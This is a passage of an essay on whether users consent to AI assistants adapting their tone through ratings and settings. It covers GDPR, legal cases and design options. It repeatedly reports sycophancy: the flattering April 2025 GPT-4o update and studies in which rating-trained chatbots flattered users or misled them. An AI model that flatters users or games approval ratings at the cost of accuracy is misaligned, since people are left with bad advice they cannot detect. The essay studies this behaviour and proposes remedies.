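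OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* explains the rule for ChatGPT, but not everyone finds it. In the OpenAI forum post *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, o.auth describes moving from a ChatGPT team plan to a Pro account, where rating buttons appeared. The user had always kept training switched off and asked whether the buttons meant that OpenAI was using the conversations. The reply linked to instructions for switching training off, which the user already knew. One post can't show how common this confusion is, but even this user, who cared about privacy, couldn't tell whether the conversations were being used.

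A rating could count as consent if the button had a notice beside it, such as "If you rate this reply, we may train on the whole chat." An owner who read the notice and then clicked would be consenting to that use of the data.

It's harder to write such a sentence about behaviour, because the company doesn't know what the click will change. The company combines the click with millions of others and with other rewards. OpenAI, for example, didn't foresee how its April 2025 update would behave. The owner could agree to take part in the process, but not to an outcome nobody can describe yet.

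Withdrawing consent is also difficult. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user, so a rating is presumably harder to find if the user later regrets it, and deleting it wouldn't undo any training already done on it.

### Continued use and accepted terms

A company can also point out that its users stay. Leaving an assistant is much easier than leaving a country, so continued use is better evidence of agreement than continued residence. If the company announces that it has made the assistant warmer, shows sample replies from before and after, and the owner keeps using it for six months, it's fair to say the owner has at least put up with the change.

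But users can't accept a change they don't know about. The owner comes back on Thursday for help with the menu, much as Raz's visitors go to the park for a walk. Some users also can't easily leave, so staying is weak evidence that they agree.

Accepting terms of service is a clearer act of agreement, because users usually click a button labelled "I agree", but they may not know what they are agreeing to. If a clause lets the company use their content to improve its services, the owner can't tell from it that a later version of the assistant may be slower to point out an incorrect rent.

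Under Article 7 of the GDPR, a company that asks for consent alongside other terms must set the request apart and put it in plain language. Anyone judging whether the person consented freely must also consider whether the company made the service conditional on consent to data use that the service didn't need. The terms may still bind the owner as a contract, but accepting them isn't informed consent to flattery.

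### An unused opt-out

The company decides whether silence counts as consent. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that the company trains on conversations by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, but not on Business, Enterprise or Edu plans. If a restaurant chain with an Enterprise plan never changes the setting, OpenAI treats that as a refusal, while it treats the same inaction by the café owner as permission. The switch that controls this is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", which describes a benefit but doesn't mention that OpenAI will train on the owner's conversations.

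Under Recital 32 of the GDPR, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. The EU's Court of Justice applied the same principle in its 2019 Planet49 judgment. Planet49 ran an online lottery whose registration page had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies to track the person's browsing. The court held that people who left the box ticked had not consented, because nobody could tell whether they had agreed; they might not have read the text or even noticed the box.

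But companies don't always need consent. Article 6(1)(f) lets them use personal data for "legitimate interests". As European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) explains, a company has to show in each case that:

- it is pursuing a lawful and clearly defined interest
- it needs the data for that purpose
- the person's rights don't override the interest

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can in principle justify developing and deploying AI models.

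People whose data a company uses on this basis can object under Article 21, for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. An opt-out can therefore have legal force even though failing to use it isn't consent. The owner who never found the switch has not agreed to training on the plan, but the training may still be lawful if the company passes the three-part test.

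The EU may soon make legitimate interests easier to rely on. The European Commission's proposed package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, includes a new article that would let companies pursue the development and operation of AI as a legitimate interest. In May 2026, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, considered moving this provision to a recital, but in September it brought it back as Article 88 bis. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

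Critics disagree about how much the article would change. European Law Blog, which analysed the draft of 2 October, expects the three-part test to survive but warns that a general declaration that AI is a legitimate interest could influence how regulators weigh everything else. It also notes that "operation" covers people's prompts and other interactions with an AI system, which would include the café owner's chats.

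The privacy campaign group noyb is harsher. Its *AI* (2026) describes the approved text as a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, and points out that the article's safeguards, including the right to object, already apply. noyb is campaigning against the text, and its reading is hard to reconcile with a test that remains in force. But the two critics agree that companies would find it easier to use personal data without consent.

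None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their own position. On 10 November, the law firm Lewis Silkin still described the changes as proposals in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

### A deliberately chosen preset

The owner who picks Candid comes much closer to valid consent. The choice is deliberate, the description gives a rough idea of what will change, the default is still available, and the owner can switch back later. Recital 32 mentions choosing technical settings as a way to consent to the use of data, if the choice clearly shows that the person accepts that use. Choosing Candid shows only that the owner wants more direct replies, not that the owner accepts training on the plan.

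A choice also means little if the company keeps undoing it. The EU's Digital Services Act deals with this for recommender systems, the software that selects which posts or products people see. Article 27 requires a platform that offers several versions of a feed to let users choose between them at any time, through a control they can reach directly and easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling.

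Facebook and Instagram had such a version, but switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, sued Meta. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had breached both articles, as Fabbri (2026) describes in *Ineffective by design*. The court held that moving around an app isn't a deliberate choice to go back to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

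A lower court ordered Meta to keep users' choices and make the control easier to reach, with a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day of delay. On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. It also rejected a complaint that the control on Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure, reasoning that people understand that a small downward arrow opens a menu.

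However, the appeal court didn't review the central finding, because Meta had withdrawn its challenge to it and said it would contest it in full proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The finding therefore still rests on one preliminary Dutch ruling.

Articles 27 and 38 were written with feeds and search results in mind, so it's doubtful whether they apply to a private chat. But the court's reasoning also fits chat assistants well. ChatGPT may let a saved memory that the user likes encouragement weaken the Candid preset. But if opening another section of Instagram isn't a decision to give up a chosen feed, thanking the assistant for a kind word isn't a decision to give up Candid either.

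### The case for adapting without asking

People often adapt to one another without asking for consent. An accountant who notices that a client is nervous will slow down, avoid jargon and perhaps start with the good news. If the accountant asked "Would you like me to be gentler with you?", the client might well be embarrassed. An assistant that had to ask permission for every such adjustment would be tactless in the same way.

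Many preferences are also easier to show than to state. The café owner may not know how long they like replies to be, but may stop reading at about the same point each time. If a settings page had a bluntness scale from 1 to 10, the owner would have to guess what a 6 sounds like. An assistant that learns from behaviour can also suit the many people who never open a settings page.

Finally, people who are constantly asked for consent click without making a decision, like someone who clicks "accept all" on forty cookie banners a week. The Council wants fewer banners, and its draft would let websites go without consent in more cases. Lewis Silkin notes that the draft also removed the Commission's plan to let people record their preferences once, through their browser. If an assistant asked about every small change, users would soon click "yes" without reading, and the company's record of their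 consent would mean very little.

These are good arguments, but the accountant differs from an AI company in scale, purpose and visibility.

An accountant who mistakes a client's smile for satisfaction misjudges one client, but a company that reads positive feedback the same way can misjudge millions of users. Through training and A/B tests, it can also learn what wins approval from nearly all of them. Scale can also help the company if it looks for missed errors, because it can check thousands of replies and find a pattern that no single accountant would see.

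The difference in purpose is not simple, because accountants also want clients to come back, and some flatter them. But an accountant has professional duties and may have to answer for failing to mention a missing 22,000. A good accountant is gentle so that the client can take in the bad news about the rent, whereas training on ratings rewards gentleness whether or not any bad news follows.

People can also sometimes detect tact. The client may notice that the accountant is choosing words carefully and ask, "What do you really think?" Most of us know that salespeople flatter, and we make some allowance for it. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people are worse at spotting flattery from an assistant. The owner can ask the assistant whether it's just being kind, but its answer isn't a reliable guide to what its training rewarded.

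The case for adapting without asking is therefore strongest for things like length, vocabulary and layout. The owner notices at once if replies have become too short, loses little, and can ask for longer ones. The case is weakest for candour, because an owner who doesn't know about the rent can't notice that the assistant has stopped mentioning it.

### Where settings fall short

Choosing a setting doesn't establish consent to all its effects, partly because labels are often vague. OpenAI's description of Candid, "direct and encouraging", could fit a reply that opens with the rent or one that mentions it only after four paragraphs of praise. An owner who turns up warmth has agreed to a friendlier tone, but not to the loss of accuracy that may come with it, because the menu doesn't list that effect.

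Defaults are a bigger problem, because a user who has never opened the settings menu gets a personality that OpenAI chose and has changed more than once. If silence isn't consent to training, it isn't consent to a default tone either, so defenders of settings can't assume that everyone who kept the defaults chose them.

Nobody knows how large that group is for most settings. Even for social media feeds, Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission, the main enforcer of the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, was looking for contractors to help it find out how often people use the controls. He also asks whether people will use better controls once they have them.

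An assistant needs a default, so the company can't leave this choice entirely to users. It can at least choose a default that users would still accept after seeing its effects. For example, if an assistant mentioned the rent in January, hardly anyone would object to that in March.

A company can also replace the model while leaving the settings menu unchanged. Suppose the owner picks Candid in January and likes how it handles a supplier's contract, and the company then replaces the model in June. If the owner consented to the menu's description, the consent carries over as long as the new replies are still "direct and encouraging", which rules out very little. The consent lapsed with the old model if the owner was agreeing to the behaviour they had seen.

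Neither reading is quite right, because choosing Candid plausibly covers ordinary differences between models but not a model that stops pointing out errors. Newspaper subscribers similarly accept that writers will come and go, but not that the paper will start printing advertisements as news. The owner might never notice such a change, so the company would have to look for it. It could give both models the same flawed business plans under the Candid preset and count the flaws each one mentions. If the new model missed many more, the company would have good reason to tell users before treating their old choice as still valid.

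### Can someone consent to flattery?

After a terrible week, the owner might write, "Just say nice things about my café." There's nothing wrong with this, because the owner knows they asked for the praise and has no reason to treat it as advice about the rent. But praise is less comforting when we remember asking for it. Flattery works best on people who believe it's sincere, and while they believe it, they aren't thinking about what they agreed to.

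People can consent in advance to something they won't recognize when it happens. Volunteers in a drug trial, for example, agree that they may receive a placebo. But unlike a preset, a trial has an end date, and volunteers can usually find out afterwards what they took. A user who chose a supportive style in January may have forgotten by March and may read "great plan" as a verdict on their figures.

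The assistant can praise the menu if the menu is good. It can probably leave out criticism too, just as patients may decline to hear a diagnosis if they understand that there may be one. But the owner's request for kindness doesn't permit the assistant to say that the figures add up when they don't.

The users who chose GPT-4o may likewise have consented to its manner, but not to bad advice that they never recognized as bad.

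China has gone further and restricted some flattery whether or not users want it. Its rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to AI services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists "excessively catering to users" among the prohibited activities, along with inducing emotional dependency or addiction and damaging users' real relationships.

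It isn't clear from the translations whether excessive catering is forbidden by itself. The Japanese version in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) reads more like a single offence, in which a provider caters to users so much that they become dependent and their relationships suffer. On that reading, ordinary flattery would remain legal. Neither version makes an exception for users who agree to the treatment. The rules also forbid providers from making psychological control or addiction a goal of the service.

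Under the final rules, consent can't excuse a service that makes its users dependent, but a provider may train on sensitive personal information from users' chats if the user gives separate consent. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that an earlier draft would have required separate consent to train on users' interaction data in general. It adds that nearly all consumer AI products in China train on users' data by default and offer an opt-out.

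The café owner's assistant would probably fall outside these rules, which exclude work assistants and question-answering services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. The fines are also small, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 US dollars) even when someone's life or health has been harmed. Officials can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is probably a stronger deterrent for a large company.

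### Harm to other people

Even a fully informed owner can accept risks only for themselves. Suppose the owner's sister lends the café 10,000 pounds because an assistant called the plan excellent. Even if the owner chose the most flattering preset, the sister had no part in that choice and may not know the preset exists. Two people who leave other jobs to work at the café are in the same position. If the plan lists their names and wages, the owner's thumbs-up may also release that personal data for training, and the owner can't consent to that for them.

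Some users can't give valid consent even for themselves. China's rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and require a parent or guardian to agree before a child under 14 can use any other service the rules cover. An age limit is fairly easy to write, but it's harder to write a rule for an adult who asks an assistant whether to shower or eat first. That person may click "I agree" as readily as anyone else, but a company that has seen hundreds of such messages has reason to doubt how freely the person is choosing.

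## Assistants that learn but ask before they change

A company can let an assistant learn from users' behaviour but require a check before what it learns changes its replies. This avoids both constant requests for permission and changes that users never notice.

### When to change, ask or do nothing

In the 1990s, designers of office software had to decide when to ask users before acting, and Horvitz set out a rule for it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system at Microsoft, LookOut, worked alongside the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value:

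expected value = p × value if the user wants the action + (1 − p) × value if the user doesn't

Here p is the estimated probability that the user wants the action. Horvitz scores outcomes from 0 to 1, but the rule is easier to follow with invented numbers that include losses. Suppose the café owner's past behaviour suggests that they want more encouraging replies. A silent change is worth 1 if the owner wants it and −4 if not. Asking costs 0.2 either way, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the owner always answers the question correctly, then:

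silent change = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

asking = p − 0.2

| Chance that the owner wants the change | Silent change | Asking | Doing nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | −0.1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Ask |
| 98% | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0 | Change silently |

Asking is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.95. If the assistant can't ask, it should make the change silently whenever p is above 0.8.

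The upper limit depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. The harm from a few unwanted emojis might be only 0.5, and then a silent change is better than asking once p passes 0.6. If the change might make the assistant leave out mistakes like the rent, the harm from an unwanted change might be 20, and asking stays best until p reaches 0.99.

Good timing makes asking less disruptive. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages. A chat assistant could save its question for the end of a conversation. If that halved the penalty for asking from 0.2 to 0.1, asking would be the best choice when p is between 0.1 and 0.975.

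Horvitz also let users set the values themselves, or just the two probabilities at which LookOut would start asking and start acting. These explicit settings controlled how much the software could do on a guess. An assistant could offer the same control over implicit personalization, so that the café owner could require it to ask before changing its tone.

The rule doesn't include any duty to ask. It treats asking only as a drawback, that of "bothering a user needlessly". A dentist who is 98% sure that a patient would agree to have a tooth pulled still asks, because the decision belongs to the patient. With the numbers above, an assistant that was 98% sure would change without asking, and in a million such cases about 20,000 people would get a change they didn't want.

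A company could fix this by first deciding which changes need permission, such as a change in candour, and using Horvitz's rule for the rest. This makes more sense than giving some value to being asked, because if that value exceeded the 0.2 penalty for asking, the assistant would ask about everything, including emojis.

The rule also works best when users can see mistakes. A LookOut user who didn't want a calendar could close it. If the assistant becomes less candid and the café owner doesn't notice, they can't undo the change, and the assistant gets no evidence that its estimate of p was wrong.

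### Proposing a setting

OpenAI has tried asking. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), an announcement from November of that year, describes an experiment that let some users adjust how concise, warm and easy to scan ChatGPT's replies were, and how often it used emojis. ChatGPT could also offer to change these settings during a conversation. For the café owner, it might work like this:

1. The owner writes, "Shorter, please, and skip the pep talk."
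2. ChatGPT offers to make its replies more concise and less warm from now on.
3. The owner accepts or declines.
4. If the owner accepts, the new settings apply in every chat, and the owner can change or remove them later.

ChatGPT offers to change a setting when it detects that a user has asked for a certain tone or style. It only has to guess whether a request made in one chat should apply to the others. Proposing a setting based on ratings would take more guesswork, because a rating doesn't show what the user liked about a reply.

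Unlike a thumbs-up button, a proposal shows the user what will change, and it reaches people who never open a settings page. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo, an OpenAI executive, argues that one default personality can't meet everyone's needs. That is a good reason to offer presets, but presets mostly help people who know what to look for. A well-timed proposal could help the others.

In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that can choose, without asking the user, whether to answer with text, a diagram or an interactive tool such as a calculator. Horvitz's rule supports this, since a user sees an unwanted diagram at once and can ask for plain text. OpenAI's release notes for that month don't mention any wider use of proposals about tone.

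Proposals work less well if people approve them out of habit. In the worked example, asking is worth 0.3 when p is 0.5, because users who don't want the change decline it. If half of all users click "yes" without reading, those users get the equivalent of a silent change plus an interruption, and the average value of asking falls to −0.7. If more than 15% of users accept by habit, the company would do better to leave the assistant unchanged.

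The wording of a proposal can also affect whether users accept it. An assistant could describe the same change by asking "Would you like me to be more supportive?" or "Would you like me to criticize your plans less?" Few people would turn down the first, but more might hesitate at the second. A company that measured its staff by how many proposals users accepted would probably end up with the first wording.

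Before saving a new style, the assistant could show the café owner its last reply in both the old style and the new one. OpenAI's coding tool Codex does something similar with a beta feature that suggests the user's next message. Pressing Tab puts the suggestion in the message box, where the user can read it again before sending it. Comparing the two styles would help the café owner only if the reply used involved a mistake that the new style left out, and the owner noticed that it was missing.

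### Showing the profile and letting users edit it

A company can also let the assistant adapt freely but show users what it has inferred about them. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has long argued for "scrutable" user models, which people can inspect and correct. Instagram has built a large version of this for its feed. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), which the company has updated twice since, describes how it works:

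1. Instagram infers a list of topics from what a user does in the app.
2. It shows the user a summary of those topics, written by AI.
3. The user types in what they want to see more or less of, or adds new topics.
4. Recommendations change throughout the app.
5. Labels such as "From Running" mark posts that Instagram recommended because of a listed topic, and the user can click on a label to change the preference.

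The feature, called Your Algorithm, began in December 2025 with Reels, Instagram's short videos. By June 2026 it also covered the main feed. The labels are especially useful because they show which line of the profile led to a post. Someone who has given up running and sees "From Running" on a post knows which line to delete.

Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, on why such a tool was needed. He said people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but recommendations made this choice matter less, and "the conversation with the system became one-sided."

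Instagram still decides what users can ask for. They can't request fewer ads, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. They also can't use the tool to get more posts from the accounts they follow, as Bell reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026), although Mosseri said they had lost this kind of control. An editable profile can let users correct what a company believes about them without changing the company's goals.

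Social Media Today predicts that people won't use the feature and suggests that Meta, which owns Instagram, is relying on that, since heavy use could reduce the time people spend in the app. It gives no figures, so this is an informed guess, but it fits what is known about other settings. If few people open the profile, it will do little to protect users overall.

ChatGPT now has a page that summarizes its memories, where users can correct details. The profile behind it has become more accurate but still has plenty of mistakes for users to correct. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and the score for staying accurate as time passes rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These scores don't measure how many entries in a typical profile are wrong.

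Models make some of their most important guesses about users afresh in each conversation, so these guesses never reach a stored profile. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. For posts by people who had behaved badly and asked whether they were in the wrong, the phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27% of Google Gemini's. The researchers also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI system than from another person, even to the same question, so the models may often be wrong about what users want.

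An assistant could tell the user about such a guess: "I've assumed you want reassurance. Would you rather I looked for problems?" This would help the café owner more than a list of topics, because the owner would see it just before relying on the answer.

But editing an assumption may not have the expected effect. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues found patterns inside the models that corresponded to particular assumptions, and changed the models' behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. Most had the predicted effect. The exception was the assumption that the user wants objectivity, which increased sycophancy when the researchers had expected it to do the reverse. Adjusting a model's internal patterns isn't the same as editing a sentence in a profile, but the result is a reason to test what each line of a profile does before telling users they can rely on it.

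Editing also does nothing about an accurate line such as "Prefers encouraging comments", which the café owner would read, agree with and leave there.

### Letting feedback change tone but not substance

To protect an owner like that, a company could limit what feedback can change. Ratings and behavioural signals could affect the length, layout and friendliness of replies, but not factual judgements, warnings or disagreement. If the owner gave a thumbs-down to a reply about the rent, the assistant might learn to mention the rent more gently, but it would still mention it.

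OpenAI described something close to this in April 2025. The company starts with the principles in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them. But the principles and the ratings shaped the same model, and nothing in the training limited the ratings to style, which resulted in that month's flattering version of GPT-4o.

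A stricter design would separate the two each time the assistant replies:

1. A model drafts an answer without seeing the user profile.
2. Another model rewrites the draft in the tone and format that the user seems to like.
3. A checker compares the two versions and rejects the rewrite if it drops a warning, changes a figure or reverses a judgement.
4. The company uses ratings to train only the model that does the rewriting.

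The separation matters because training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. In the stricter design, the model that works out the answer never learns from ratings, so this kind of training can't make it less accurate. This design replies more slowly and uses more computing, since every message needs a draft, a rewrite and a check.

The checker has the hardest job, because changing an answer's style often changes what it claims. In an example from the GPT-5.1 announcement, a user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that "most people probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI presents as warmer and more empathetic, answers, "no, they didn't". Neither model could know what the people in the meeting thought, so dropping "probably" improves the tone but makes the claim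 stronger than the evidence allows.

The same can happen with the café plan. "The rent is 24,000 a year, so this plan loses money" and "It might be worth double-checking the rent!" both contain a warning about the rent, so a checker that only counted warnings would pass either one. A better checker would test what readers take away, for example by giving each version to people who haven't seen the plan and asking whether the café would make a profit. Language models could replace those readers in routine checks if the company regularly compared their answers with people's.

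Even if the checker works, a strict limit can preserve useless warnings, which feedback is a good way to find. A pharmacist who asks about drug doses doesn't need advice to consult a pharmacist, and might reasonably give it a thumbs-down every time it appears. If feedback could never remove a warning, the assistant would keep repeating it. The company could let the pharmacist switch off that type of warning with an explicit setting, or have experts review warnings that many users dislike. Either is slower than learning directly from the ratings, but it prevents warnings from being removed just because many users want to hear less bad news.

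Factual judgements are also hard to define. Whether the rent is 2,000 a month is a question of fact, and whether to paint the café yellow is a matter of taste, but whether the owner is ready to run a business is somewhere in between. If a company protected every opinion from feedback, its assistant would argue with users even about matters of taste, such as the paint colour.

### Checking feedback against later evidence

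The remaining approach is to go on learning from feedback but test it against evidence that users can't supply at once. Liang and colleagues did this by letting simulated shoppers see how a purchase turned out before they rated a chatbot. They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half one trained on ratings given in hindsight. The test went as follows:

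1. Each participant saw a list of products with some features hidden, and a requirement such as 8K resolution.
2. They asked the chatbot about the feature or the price.
3. They decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.
4. Those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement.
5. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

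| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no real difference between the chatbots. By the second rating, one chatbot's score had dropped by more than a point. Honesty barely lowered the other chatbot's ratings, even the immediate ones.

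Liang and colleagues also checked whether participants' immediate ratings were related to the real benefit they got. They found a relationship for the chatbot trained in hindsight, but no significant one for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. This suggests that immediate ratings can be informative until a company trains an assistant to raise them.

The training may also have effects beyond shopping. On a standard test of whether models make things up, the model trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings. The differences in sycophancy were much smaller.

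The shopping task was simpler than business advice. Each purchase had one requirement, and participants found out within minutes whether the product met it. They chose from fixed questions, and the chatbot gave prepared answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences take a long time to unfold and have several causes. A café, for example, can fail because of the rent, the weather or a new competitor.

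For such cases, a company could survey the owner six months after the question about the plan, asking whether the advice had proved sound. This gives the owner time to discover the rent, but many people won't answer, and owners whose cafés have closed may no longer have an account. The survey would therefore tend to reach owners whose plans had worked.

Audits don't depend on what users notice, but having experts check a random sample of replies about business plans would take far longer than Amazon's weekly checks of requests to Alexa. Suppose one version of an assistant misses the main error in 15% of plans and another misses it in 12%. The company would need to check about 2,000 replies from each to tell them apart reliably. At 20 minutes a reply, that is more than 1,300 hours, or about eight months' work for one person. A large company could do this for a major release, but not for each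 of the dozens of small changes it tries in a year.

Audits also intrude on privacy, because someone has to read the plan. The company could ask for permission, but users who agree may have different plans from those who refuse.

To measure the effect of adaptation, the company needs a comparison group whose assistant doesn't adapt. It can easily create one for user profiles by switching them off for a random 1% of accounts. But when ratings have trained the shared model, the company has to keep an older or separately trained version running for the comparison group, and those users may miss other improvements. The company has to compare the groups on audited mistakes or later outcomes, because comparing only ratings and return visits would repeat the mistake OpenAI made with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

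A comparison group could also help a company estimate the loss from an unwanted change, which Horvitz's rule uses. The worked example sets this loss at 4, but a company that relies on ratings cannot measure it. If audits showed that encouraging assistants missed many more errors in business plans than the unadapted version did, the company would have a reason to raise the loss from 4 to 20 and ask the café owner before making the change.
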